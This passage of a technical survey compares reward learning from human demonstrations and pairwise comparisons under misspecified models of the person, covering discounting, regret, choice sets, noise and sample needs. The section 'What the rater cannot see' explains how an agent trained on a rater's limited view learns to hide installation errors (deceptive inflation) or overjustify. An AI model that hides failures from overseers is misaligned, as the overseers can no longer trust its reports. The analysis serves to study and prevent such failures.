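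These are all worst-case results, so a single pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. They don't show how often a learner would pick the bad reward. In the discount example, a learner biased towards small numbers would choose a reward close to (−1, 0) rather than one like (21, 200). Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some failures, if the true reward is among those that remain. They also outline a version of the analysis in which the guarantee only has to hold with high probability. Skalse's later treatment brings the theory together and extends it to wider classes of policies.

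### People whose patience changes

Assuming the wrong kind of discounting is a worse error than using the wrong value of γ. The standard models weight a reward t steps away by γᵗ, the only form of discounting under which people never change their minds as time passes. Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting, with weights of 1/(1 + kt), describes people better.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* illustrates the difference with a gym example. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later have a reward of 30. With k = 1, the plan to buy and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

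The same reward can therefore produce three behaviours. A "resolute" person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A "naïve" person buys the membership and then goes home. A "sophisticated" person foresees going home and never buys the membership.

Suppose a learner watches the naïve person and assumes they are an optimal demonstrator with ordinary discounting, for whom going home is always worth 0. Such a demonstrator would pay for a membership and then go home only if paying were no worse than going home at once. The learner therefore infers that the person doesn't mind the fee, even though it costs them 1.

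Even the correct model of the demonstrator isn't enough to train an agent that discounts in the ordinary way. For all three kinds of people, in nearly every task with a maximum episode length, each reward has another that produces the same noisy behaviour but a different optimal policy under ordinary discounting. The only exception is when γ equals the weight the person gives to the next step, which is 0.5 in the gym example. The paper leaves the effects of assuming the wrong discount function to later work.

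### When reward error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion, although they also begin with a negative result. They measure error in the model as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and assumed policies, which is zero when the policies are identical. They measure error in the reward as the squared distance between the real and inferred reward parameters.

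They prove that in any task with continuous actions, for any assumed model and any data set, some demonstrator is arbitrarily close to the model and yet leads the learner to infer a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. Every action in the data is also the demonstrator's most likely one in that state, so the result doesn't depend on the demonstrator having taken unlikely actions.

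The construction makes the demonstrator unusually likely to take exactly the actions in the data. In one example, the action is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward favours high actions if a parameter θ is near 1 and low actions if it is near 0. The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational unless θ is below 0.001, in which case the probability density in a narrow window around one particular action is a billion times higher.

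Suppose the window is around 0.9 and the data consist of that one action. The learner infers that θ is near 1, although a demonstrator with θ near 0 is far more likely to have produced it. If the window is a trillionth wide, that demonstrator chooses an action inside it less than one time in a thousand, so the real and assumed policies are nearly identical. Because the demonstrator would so rarely produce the data that mislead the learner, Hong and colleagues consider the construction unlikely to arise in practice.

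Their positive result needs two assumptions. Exactly one set of reward parameters must fit the data best under the true model. The log-probability of every action, as a function of those parameters, must also curve downwards by at least some amount c in every direction, for both the real and the assumed demonstrator. Under these assumptions,

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × expected divergence,

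where the divergence is an average over the states that the demonstrator visits. Halving the divergence therefore halves the bound. Hong and colleagues also prove that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor or in the transition probabilities.

These further bounds can be very loose. In the two-state task with rewards no larger than 1, the discounting bound allows a divergence of 3.6 between maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.89. Their actual divergence under (−1, 0) is less than 0.00001.

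Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in three grid worlds, where the only unknown was the reward for reaching a goal. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often they would slip or gave too little weight to later rewards. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence. They found the same in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, where the unknown was the position of the landing pad and the demonstrators either underestimated the power they needed or were still learning to fly.

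Finally, the researchers collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players, then gave the learner a series of models of the demonstrator, ranging from a near-optimal pilot to the imitation policy. The closer the model was to the imitation policy, the more accurate the inferred reward was.

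This experiment moves a model closer to human behaviour in only one way, by mixing in more of the right answer. A psychologist's improved model might get closer in a different way. The tests also date from 2022, and each has only one unknown number, which is the easiest case for the theory.

### Why the two findings are compatible

The two groups disagree partly because Hong and colleagues' assumptions rule out the ambiguity that causes the failures in Skalse and Abate's examples. If both x and y are unknown in the two-state task, every reward on the line 0.1y − x = 1 gives the same behaviour. The log-probability of each action is constant along that line, so it can't curve downwards in every direction, and the linear bound doesn't apply.

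Suppose instead that the learner knows y = 10 and the true reward is (0, 10). If the learner assumes γ = 0.89 instead of 0.9, it infers x = 0.1 instead of 0. The error in x is ten times the error in γ, and finishing remains optimal. When the learner didn't know y, the same mistake in γ allowed it to choose (21, 200).

Even when the learner knows one reward, a small error can lead the agent to the wrong action. If the true x is 19 and the learner knows only that y = 200, the same mistake in γ gives x = 21. The error is still proportional, but the agent now stays when it should finish. Hong and colleagues bound the error in the reward's parameters and acknowledge that some environments amplify small errors. Skalse and Abate measure the effect on the order of policies, and object that two rewards can have similar parameters and still rank all policies in opposite orders. They also call the curvature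 assumption "rather opaque", and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it.

A nearly correct model of the demonstrator is much more useful to a designer who can use outside knowledge to rule out large rewards that cancel each other.

### Biases that reveal more

Irrational demonstrations can be more informative than rational ones. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrators with eight kinds of bias or noise, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control over chance events. In 20 small random tasks, a learner that knew the exact bias updated its beliefs about 64 possible rewards. Given enough data, seven of the eight kinds led to better inference than perfect rationality did, at least at some strengths. The exception was a bias modelled on prospect theory, in which people give extra weight to losses.

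A biased person can reveal more about their reward than a rational one, because a rational person may act the same way under many different rewards. Suppose finishing in the two-state task is painful, with y = −10, and the reward for staying is either −2 or −4 per step. A rational person with γ = 0.9 finishes at once in both cases. A short-sighted person with γ = 0.7 puts it off forever if the reward for staying is −2 but finishes if it is −4, so an observer can tell the two rewards apart.

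Chan and colleagues found the same in a simulated driving task with four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the learner gained almost no information about the reward. A driver who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much it valued speed, and the learner gained about half the information needed to identify the reward.

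These gains depended on the learner knowing the demonstrator's bias. When the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality instead, its inferences were so poor that it could have done better by ignoring the demonstrations and keeping its initial beliefs. Whether the learner had the right model mattered much more than which bias the demonstrator had.

For example, suppose the learner in the painful task considers penalties for staying of 0, 2 and 4 equally likely. The true penalty is 2, and the short-sighted person stays ten times in a row. If the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, it expects a person facing a penalty of 2 to stay with probability 0.27 each time, and a person facing no penalty to stay almost always. After ten stays, the probability it gives the true penalty falls from one in three to about one in 500,000. More data would make it more certain that staying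 has no penalty. An agent trained on the inferred reward would never finish the task, and would get a true return of −20 instead of −10.

Chan and colleagues scored the learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, a measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily. Their comparison with the initial beliefs therefore shows that the learner was overconfident, but it does not show how badly an agent trained on the learner's conclusions would have behaved.

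An approximate model was often good enough. A learner that knew the kind of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner that mistook a short planning horizon for a low discount factor, or the reverse, also usually did much better. These results are consistent with the theorem that no error in the discount factor is safe, because the learner had only 64 possible rewards, each built from three numbers, and so had little room to choose large rewards that cancel.

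Chan and colleagues simulated all the demonstrators in this 2021 study because they could not choose a real person's bias or know that person's true reward. They suggest that designers might train people to demonstrate in a short-sighted way, but they did not test whether people can do this reliably.

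## Do comparisons withstand a wrong model of the person better?

Comparisons avoid some of the errors that mislead a learner about demonstrators. Someone who compares two finished recordings by their return doesn't have to plan, predict what an action will do or carry it out well, so a model of their answers can leave out these abilities.

Suppose a person in the two-state task has the reward (−1, 0) but wrongly believes that the "finish" button is broken, so that pressing it leaves the agent in A with the usual reward of −1. When demonstrating, they expect both buttons to do the same thing, so they press each half the time. A learner that assumes the person's beliefs are correct infers that d = 0. But if they compare a recording of finishing at once with one of staying once, they prefer the first with probability 0.731 at β = 1, and the learner correctly infers that d = 1.

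Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) make this argument in an appendix to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, but did not test it. Marklund and Van Roy likewise suggest that separating people's goals from their beliefs may require weaker assumptions with comparisons than with demonstrated actions.

The argument doesn't cover discounting. Suppose the person discounts at 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.89. With demonstrations, this mistake allowed a learner to infer (21, 200) and train an agent that never finishes. Comparing finishing at once with staying once gives the learner the same equation as before, 0.11y − x = 1, which (21, 200) satisfies.

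The learner can detect the mistake from a second pair. The person prefers staying once to staying twice with log-odds of 0.9, but the learner expects 0.89, and no reward fits both pairs. However, noticing the discrepancy would take roughly 200,000 answers about the second pair. Demonstrations can't reveal the mistake in this task, because for any frequency of finishing, there is a reward that fits it under whatever discount factor the learner assumes. A designer can avoid the problem by having people compare single steps with empty segments, since the return of a single step doesn't depend on the discount factor.

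Some other errors show up in the answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning for language models, notes that people's preferences can form a cycle when they judge different pairs by different attributes. Someone might prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, which no reward can explain. Differences between people are harder to detect. The survey cites a proof that pairwise answers can't reveal how preferences vary within a group, and that the learner would need rankings of three or more options.

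### Regret mistaken for return

If people judge segments by regret but the learner assumes they judge by return, their answers may still always be consistent with the learner's model. Both models assume that a person adds up one number for each step of a segment and compares the totals. That number is the reward in the return model and the optimal advantage in the regret model. A learner that assumes return therefore learns the optimal advantage, or an approximation of it, and treats it as the reward.

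Knox and colleagues prove that the exact optimal advantage, used as a reward, has the same optimal policies as the true reward. Its highest value in every state is zero, so the best total an agent can collect from any state is also zero. The agent then has no reason to prefer one future state to another and can take the action with the highest immediate reward. The optimal advantage also puts all policies in the same order as the true reward does, because the two differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

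Using the advantage as a reward can even speed up learning. An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't have to discover the distant consequences of its actions, because the advantage already includes them. In 100 grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that such agents learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 simulated comparisons than from the true reward.

The designer's choice of discount factor also stops affecting what the agent does. Suppose the true reward is (1, 11) and the person discounts at 0.9. Finishing is then worth 0.1 more than staying, so the advantages are −0.1 for staying and 0 for finishing. An agent trained on these advantages will finish under any discount factor the designer uses.

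Knox and colleagues use this result to reinterpret how developers trained language models such as ChatGPT. The developers fitted a reward to comparisons of single replies, then trained the model as if each reply ended the conversation. This is hard to justify if the learned function is a reward, because each reply affects the rest of the conversation. If people judge replies by regret, the learned function already accounts for the rest of the conversation, so the model should simply give the highest-scoring reply.

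The guarantee fails if the highest learned value isn't zero in every state. For example, if all the values in one state are 0.2 too high, the agent gets a bonus of 0.2 on every visit and may take a detour to return. These errors cause the bias described earlier towards seeking or avoiding the end of an episode.

The guarantee also assumes that people judge segments by their full regret. Suppose they instead judge a segment by its return plus the value they expect afterwards, as in Marklund and Van Roy's model, which *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) also uses. Suppose the true reward is 0 for staying and 10 for finishing. Staying then scores 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the agent can still finish on the next step, while finishing scores 10 and a step in the absorbing state scores 0. A learner that assumes people judge by return infers from comparisons of these steps that the reward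 is 9 for staying and 10 for finishing. It counts the value of being able to finish later as a reward for staying, so an agent that optimizes the inferred reward stays on every step and never finishes.

Someone who judged by regret would subtract the starting value of 10 from the scores for staying and finishing, giving (−1, 0), and the agent would finish. But the participants in the delivery van study seemed to subtract only about half of the starting value. Subtracting half here would give (4, 5), and the agent would still stay forever. The learner's assumption is therefore safe for people who judge purely by return or purely by regret, but can fail for people in between.

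A learner that mistakes regret for return also fails to learn what chance outcomes are worth. Someone who judges by regret is indifferent between winning and losing the earlier gamble, so the learner infers that both outcomes are worth 0. An agent trained on that reward would have no reason to gamble even if the odds improved.

The opposite mistake can do harm even when chance plays no part. If people judge by return but the learner assumes regret, the learner can turn (1, 2) into (−1, 0), like the correction that Knox and colleagues don't recommend. This can train an agent to finish when it should stay.

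The return model can give poor results even when it describes people accurately. Knox and colleagues also simulated people who followed each model exactly, and gave the learner the matching model. The regret model still produced near-optimal policies more often for every size of data set.

### The options a person could choose from

To learn from a choice, a learner needs to know the choice set, meaning the alternatives the person chose from. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formalises six kinds of feedback by their choice sets. For a comparison, the choice set is the two trajectories shown to the person. For a demonstration, it is all possible trajectories, but a real person may be unable to perform some of them or may not think of them.

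*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both would infer that they like paying more.

An error like this can make the learner infer the opposite of the true reward. Suppose the "finish" button in the two-state task unlocks only after five stays. Someone with reward (−1, 0) finishes as soon as they can, after the fifth stay. If the learner assumes they could have stayed anywhere from zero to five times, five stays is the worst option under their true reward, so the learner infers that they like staying. If the learner had allowed for up to ten stays, five would have been a middling choice, and it would have inferred a d close to zero.

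Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with simulated demonstrators in four grid worlds containing lava and a goal. The demonstrator chose the best trajectory from one set, while the learner assumed the choice came from a different set. For each type of error, they ran 24 cases and measured how much return an agent lost because its learner assumed the wrong set.

| Best option | How the two sets differ | Mean loss |
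|---|---|---|
| Available to the person | The learner leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Available to the person | The learner adds options the person lacks | −0.04 |
| Available to the person | Both | −0.001 |
| Only in the learner's set | The learner adds options the person lacks | 0.228 |
| Only in the learner's set | Both | 2.059 |

The last row is the only case in which the person's choice can be the worst option in the learner's set. The median loss in that row was zero and the largest was 24.7, so a few failures account for much of the high average. In the first two rows, the person would make the same choice from either set, so swapping the sets turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, which makes the case in the last row less likely.

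Under another, more realistic bias, the person considered only trajectories that ended at the goal. The best trajectory avoided the lava without reaching the goal, so the person demonstrated a long route through lava instead. The agent lost 0.666 as a result.

Freedman and colleagues tested only demonstrations and left other kinds of feedback to future work. Comparisons should be less prone to this error, because the experimenter chooses the options. But people can still judge a clip against options they aren't shown. For example, someone who judges by regret compares each clip with the best they think the agent could have done, and they may be wrong about what was possible.

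### What the rater cannot see

A rater comparing two trajectories may not see everything that happened in them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that such a rater forms beliefs about what probably happened and compares the expected returns. If the learner assumes the rater saw everything, it learns how good each trajectory looks to the rater, which can differ from how good it is.

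In one of their examples, an agent installs software while the rater reads only a log. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10, a failure with an error message −5, a failure with the message hidden −6, and not trying 0. On average, installing is worth 2.5 if the agent leaves any errors visible and 2 if it hides them.

An empty log could mean the agent hid a failure or never tried. A rater who thinks these are equally likely values an empty log at −3 and a visible error at −5. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 3.5 on average, and an agent trained on the rater's answers learns to hide them. Installing openly looks better only if the rater thinks the probability that an empty log means a hidden failure is above 5/6.

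Lang and colleagues consider cases where the policy that looks best to the rater isn't optimal and the optimal policy doesn't look best. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, compared with the optimal policy. Deceptive inflation means making the rater overestimate the policy's return more. Overjustification means sacrificing return to keep the rater from underestimating it. For example, an agent overjustifies if it fills the log with details the rater doesn't want, just to prove that the installation worked.

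Knowing exactly what the rater believes doesn't always solve the problem. The rater gives the same answers under two return functions exactly when the difference between the functions has the same average under each of the rater's possible beliefs. In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. If the rater thinks both are equally likely, the learner can't distinguish a return of 10 for each from a return of −80 for success without hiding and 100 for success with hiding. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change the optimal policy. An agent trained on the second pair of returns would hide errors even though the learner's model of the rater was correct.

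Lang and colleagues tested their method on simulated raters in four settings. Ignoring what the rater couldn't see never produced the optimal policy, while modelling the rater's beliefs produced it in three of the four. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the rater's answers did not determine the returns.

If the answers determine the returns up to a constant, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause at most proportional errors in the inferred returns. Hong and colleagues proved a similar bound for demonstrations, also by assuming that the data determine the reward. The two theorems therefore don't show that comparisons are more robust, since each assumes away the ambiguity that causes the worst errors.

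When the learner can't see the true state, it has to estimate it from observations using a learned model of the environment, so errors in that model affect learning from comparisons too. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, bound the resulting error in the reward by a sum of three terms. The first is sampling error, which shrinks as people make more comparisons. The second comes from errors in the model of the environment and remains however many comparisons people make. The third is a bias from the regularisation that keeps the estimate stable.

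The bound requires that errors in the state estimate don't build up over time. Zolnouri and Cayci guarantee this with the condition

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

Here κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states under the same action, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. Both range from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). If κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, then α = 0.5, and the bound on the accumulated error is at most twice the bound for a single step.

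This condition excludes many simple tasks. In the two-state task, "stay" always leads from A back to A, while every action in T leads back to T. These outcomes don't overlap, so κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1. Errors may still remain small in such tasks, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### The wrong amount of noise

A wrong β is harmless if it only rescales the inferred reward. But a learner that fixes the reward's size in advance can't compensate by rescaling it. With little data, a wrong β also makes the learner too confident or too cautious.

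Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person with reward (−1, 0) and β = 0.1 says they prefer staying once to finishing immediately, a mistake they make 47.5% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 10 gives this mistake a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so it almost rules out the true reward after one such answer. If the learner assumes too low a β and the person never errs, the true reward still fits at least as well as any other, but the learner is less certain of it.

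The researchers tested this in grid worlds with 1,000 candidate rewards, all of the same size, and five pieces of feedback at a time. When the simulated person was much noisier than the learner assumed, estimating β first gave much better results for both demonstrations and comparisons, so the wrong assumption hurt learning from both. To estimate β, the researchers had the simulated person give feedback for rewards that the learner already knew, which they acknowledge may be difficult with real people.

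A rater's mistakes may also be systematic. Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted raters, who gave too little weight to rewards late in a trajectory. Estimating β improved the results. But even a learner given the exact bias could recover the reward well only over a narrow range of discount factors. This range seems to be narrower than for demonstrations, likely because demonstrators make a new choice at every step, while raters give one answer for the whole trajectory. At γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps into a trajectory counts for about a thousandth as much as an immediate one, so the learner can infer almost nothing about it from the rater's answer.

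*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tests algorithms on simulated raters with many kinds of irrationality, and measures both how well each algorithm performs and how well it copes with the irrationality. Since the benchmark is for algorithms that learn from comparisons, it can show which of these algorithms are more robust, but not whether comparisons are more robust than demonstrations.

### Studies that used both kinds of data

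Very few studies compare the two sources directly. A fair test would have people with the same known bias give both demonstrations and comparisons, have the learner make the same error about them in each case, and compare the resulting policies. Ghosal and colleagues ran the closest simulated test, but short-sightedness is the only systematic bias they applied to both sources.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The comparisons were close to optimal, so estimating β made little difference to what the learner inferred from them, but it improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations. The researchers had made the controls slippery to make demonstrating harder, so the study can't show which task people usually do better.

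*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) and a later paper on the same system, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), describe a study in which people trained a robot by two methods, one using five demonstrations and the other using one demonstration and fifteen comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts so that a simulated person would teach the robot about equally well with either method.

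With demonstrations alone, the learner sometimes put so much weight on avoiding an obstacle that the robot didn't try to reach its goal. Both papers suggest that learning from comparisons may be more robust to badly chosen features and a lack of varied training, but the 2019 paper leaves a rigorous test to future work. Neither of these problems is a wrong model of the person, and the method that used comparisons also included a demonstration. One participant also found it hard to tell what the comparison questions meant.

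The theory also covers demonstrations more thoroughly than comparisons. Skalse gives the exact conditions under which several models of demonstrators tolerate errors, and notes that the same tools can be applied to other models of behaviour. For comparisons, the results of Knox and colleagues and of Lang and colleagues each cover one kind of error.

### When each source is safer

Which source is better depends partly on how reliable the person is. Ghosal and colleagues measured how much a learner could expect to find out from its best available question, assuming the person was equally reliable (had the same β) in both tasks. Comparisons were more informative when β was low, and demonstrations when it was high. An unreliable demonstrator has many actions to choose from, and most of their choices may reveal little. A comparison can limit them to two options that differ in an important way.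 This advantage shrinks if the learner doesn't know what to ask about, because it may then offer two options the person likes equally.

Comparisons are therefore safer than demonstrations when people can't perform the task well or misunderstand how their actions work, but can see everything important in the recordings. They are also safer when the learner doesn't know which actions the person could have taken. The designer needs a reason to believe people judge by return or by regret in full, and needs to settle the reward offset if episodes can end.

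Demonstrations are safer than comparisons when people know the task and can control it well, but a rater watching a recording would miss important events. The learner must then know the transition probabilities and how the demonstrator discounts, or have outside knowledge that rules out large rewards that cancel each other out.

If neither set of conditions holds, a designer may still be able to train people to follow the assumed model, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did with raters.

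## Which comparisons are needed, and how many?

Even with the right model of the person, comparisons determine return differences only between trajectories linked by a chain of comparisons. If people compare trajectory 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, the learner can add the two differences to get the difference between 1 and 3. If they also compare 4 with 5, but never compare either with the first three, the returns of 4 and 5 could both be 100 higher without changing any answer.

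Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, any reward that reproduces the probability of each answer gives each trajectory its true return plus one shared constant. Linking 100 trajectories takes only 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs. The theorem doesn't cover trajectories that nobody compared.

### Predicting trajectories outside the chain

A restricted form of reward can extend the result to other trajectories. In the two-state task, a single pair reveals d, which determines every other return gap. More generally, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of p known features, and a chain links p + 1 trajectories. Let fᵢ be the feature totals of trajectory i, and let e be the errors in the learned weights. The learned returns are all off by the same constant K, so for every trajectory

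fᵢ · e − K = 0.

This gives p + 1 equations in p + 1 unknowns, the p errors and K, which explains the earlier condition on the table of feature totals with an added column of ones. If no column is a combination of the others (the table has rank p + 1), every unknown must be zero, so the learned weights are exact. Linking the trajectories takes p comparisons, and fewer could not be enough because each comparison gives only one equation about the p weights.

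For example, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a driver who cares twice as much about time as about fuel. One route costs 1.8 in time and 2.0 in fuel, and another costs 2.1 and 1.2. With weights of 2 and 1, the returns are −5.6 and −5.4. At β = 1, the driver prefers the first route with probability 0.450, which tells the learner that

0.3w₁ − 0.8w₂ = −0.2.

The weights (2, 1) satisfy this equation, but so do (10, 4). Suppose a third route has a time of 2.0 and a fuel use of 2.0. The driver prefers the first route to this one with probability 0.599, so 0.2w₁ = 0.4. The two equations together give w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1.

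If we plot each route by its time and fuel, the condition is that the three points don't lie on a line. A third route halfway between the first two would only give the first equation again, with both sides halved. In the two-state task, all trajectories lie on a single line.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues caution that p + 1 trajectories are enough only in the best case. A designer usually doesn't know whether the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features or which comparisons would satisfy the condition.

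### How far apart the options should be

The derivation assumes that the learner knows each answer probability exactly. With N yes-or-no answers about a pair, the estimate of the return gap has a typical error of about

1 / (β√(N p(1 − p))).

The term p(1 − p) is proportional to the slope of the logistic curve. It is largest when people choose each option half the time, and close to zero when they almost always choose the same one.

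The third route takes only 0.2 longer than the first. After 400 answers, the estimated gap would typically be off by 0.1, so the estimate of w₁ would be off by 0.5. If the third route used the same fuel but took 1.2 longer than the first, the typical error in w₁ would be only 0.15. If it took 5 longer, the driver would probably never choose it in 400 answers, so the learner would know that time matters but not how much.

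In the earlier choice between a risky action and a safe one, people at β = 1 who compare winning with the safe outcome err only about 1.2 times in 10,000 answers if r_win is 9, and about 0.17 times in 10,000 if it is 11. Telling these two rates apart with about a 5% chance of error either way would take roughly 50,000 answers. At β = 0.1, people make more mistakes, so about 1,400 answers would be enough.

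A chain of comparisons can avoid the flat part of the curve. Suppose r_win is 11 and the experimenter can show people four other outcomes with rewards evenly spaced between 0 and 11, so that each outcome is 2.2 better than the one below it. About 280 answers, divided among the five neighbouring pairs, would measure r_win with a typical error of 1. Comparing winning directly with the safe outcome would take about 60,000 answers for the same accuracy.

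The most efficient spacing is about 2.4/β, where people choose the worse option about one time in twelve. Closer spacing makes each gap easier to measure, but the chain needs more links, and their errors add up.

### Long episodes and missing behaviour

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a bound that takes this flattening into account. Their learner has n comparisons of recorded trajectories and cannot collect more. Each episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so two returns can differ by at most H. The bound on how much return the learned policy loses, relative to the best one, includes the factor √(1 + 1/α), where

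α = (β²/2) · p(1 − p)

and p is the answer probability when the returns differ by H. This curvature constant measures how sharply the fit to the answers worsens as the inferred gap moves away from the true one, in the flattest part of the curve. At H = 11 and β = 1, p(1 − p) is about 0.17 in 10,000, almost the same as the error rate when r_win is 11.

The number of comparisons needed to guarantee a given loss grows in proportion to 1 + 1/α. This multiplier grows exponentially with βH. At β = 1, it is about 300 for 5-step episodes and about 44,000 for 10-step episodes. Ren and Xie describe the bound as having the same leading dependence on episode length as their bound for noisy scores of each trajectory's return, apart from constants of the comparison model. But those constants include this multiplier, so they matter a great deal for long episodes.

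The multiplier may be far too large when most pairs have similar returns, because it is calculated as if every pair fell on the flattest part of the curve. Ren and Xie prove that, with noisy scores and good coverage of the best policy's actions, about H⁴/ε² trajectories are enough to get within ε of the best return, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that in the worst case this many are needed. For comparisons, they prove only that a certain number is enough.

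The bound also depends on a coverage coefficient. For each action in each state at each step, divide how often the best policy takes it by how often the policy that produced the recordings does. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios. If the recordings contain an action only a hundredth as often as the best policy takes it, the coefficient is at least 100, and the guarantee requires at least 100 times as many comparisons as with a coefficient of 1. If the recordings never contain that action, there is no guarantee.

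### Accurate predictions, poor policies

A learned reward can predict people's answers well and still produce a bad policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this with three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch. For each task, they recorded 324 trajectories from a trained expert, with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones. A program then used the true reward to compare all 52,326 pairs without error.

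The researchers trained a neural network on these answers and tested it on 1,770 pairs from separate trajectories. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Task | Correct on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
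| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward rated the bad policy above the good one. In feeding, for example, it gave the bad policy 277 and the good policy 124, while their true returns were −27 and 129. The training algorithm had therefore maximised the reward it was given, but that reward was wrong.

The feeding robot learned to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Nearly all the recorded trajectories approached from the front, where the feature table's columns for distance to the mouth and signed difference in position nearly match, so comparisons provide little information about how to divide the weight between them. The division matters behind the head, where moving further away increases the distance but continues to improve the signed difference. The new pairs came from the same kind of trajectories, so they couldn't reveal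 the mistake either.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure "reward confusion", in which the learned reward depends on chance correlations in the training data. In the reaching task, the robot learned to spin its arm because the arm's speed was slightly correlated with the reward. Removing irrelevant features such as speed greatly improved the policy there, but it didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading feature was part of the true reward.

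More comparisons helped much more in some tasks than in others. Going from 780 to 52,326 pairs raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3% in feeding, but only from 0% to 1.3% in scratching. Scratching improved greatly once the researchers gave the network a feature that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch. In HalfCheetah, a running task whose reward depends mainly on forward speed, the learned reward was roughly correct with 7,140 or more pairs.

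Tien and colleagues also simulated people who made Boltzmann errors. The learned reward still predicted new answers well, but the policies became much worse. In the data sets they checked, fewer than 3% of the answers were wrong, which suggests most pairs had large return gaps. Errors on such pairs provide little information about the gap's size, which may be why the errors did not help here as they do with unlimited data.

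One possible remedy is to collect comparisons of the behaviour that the learned reward encourages. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues added comparisons involving ten trajectories from the latest policy in each of 50 rounds, but the problem persisted. Programs supplied all the answers and the networks were small, so the success rates may not carry over to other systems. But the results do show that accuracy on similar pairs is not enough to validate a learned reward.

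### One answer or one demonstration?

A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, while a demonstration can provide more because it contains many choices. Suppose a task has eight equally likely goals and a reliable person walks straight to one of them. That one demonstration identifies the goal, but identifying it from comparisons would take at least three of them.

Ghosal and colleagues found that reliable people's demonstrations narrow down a set of possible rewards more than their comparisons do. But reliable demonstrators can be much less useful for measuring the size of a reward gap.

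In the two-state task with β = 1 and d = 1, a demonstration contains 1.37 choices on average. For estimating d, each choice is as informative as one comparison between finishing at once and staying once, so the demonstration provides more information than that comparison. But comparing finishing at once with staying three times provides about 1.6 times as much information as a demonstration. (Information here means Fisher information: doubling it halves the squared error of a good estimate from a large sample.)

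If d were 10, the demonstrator would almost never stay by mistake. An experimenter could instead ask people to compare staying 14 times with staying 15 times. Discounting reduces the gap between their returns to about 2.3, so people would make mistakes often enough to reveal its size. Each answer would provide almost 100 times as much information about d as a demonstration. But the experimenter needs a rough idea of d to choose such a pair.

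Comparisons are popular partly because they cost less than expert demonstrations, according to the 2024 paper on reward confusion. In the earlier robot study, fifteen comparisons replaced four demonstrations. At that rate, comparisons save time only if each takes less than about 27% as long as a demonstration.

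## What is gained by using both kinds of data?

If two sources of data each separate some rewards that the other cannot, together they leave less ambiguity than either does alone. Skalse and colleagues state this as a theorem. Let (f, g) be the combined source, which gives a learner both f(R) and g(R). If neither f ≤ g nor g ≤ f holds, then (f, g) is strictly less ambiguous than either f or g alone.

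A reward fits the combined data only if it fits both parts, so adding a source never adds ambiguity. Since f ≤ g fails, there are two rewards with the same f but different g, which the combined source separates and f alone does not. The same argument works with f and g swapped. The theorem therefore guarantees less ambiguity for at least some true rewards, but these may not include a particular person's reward.

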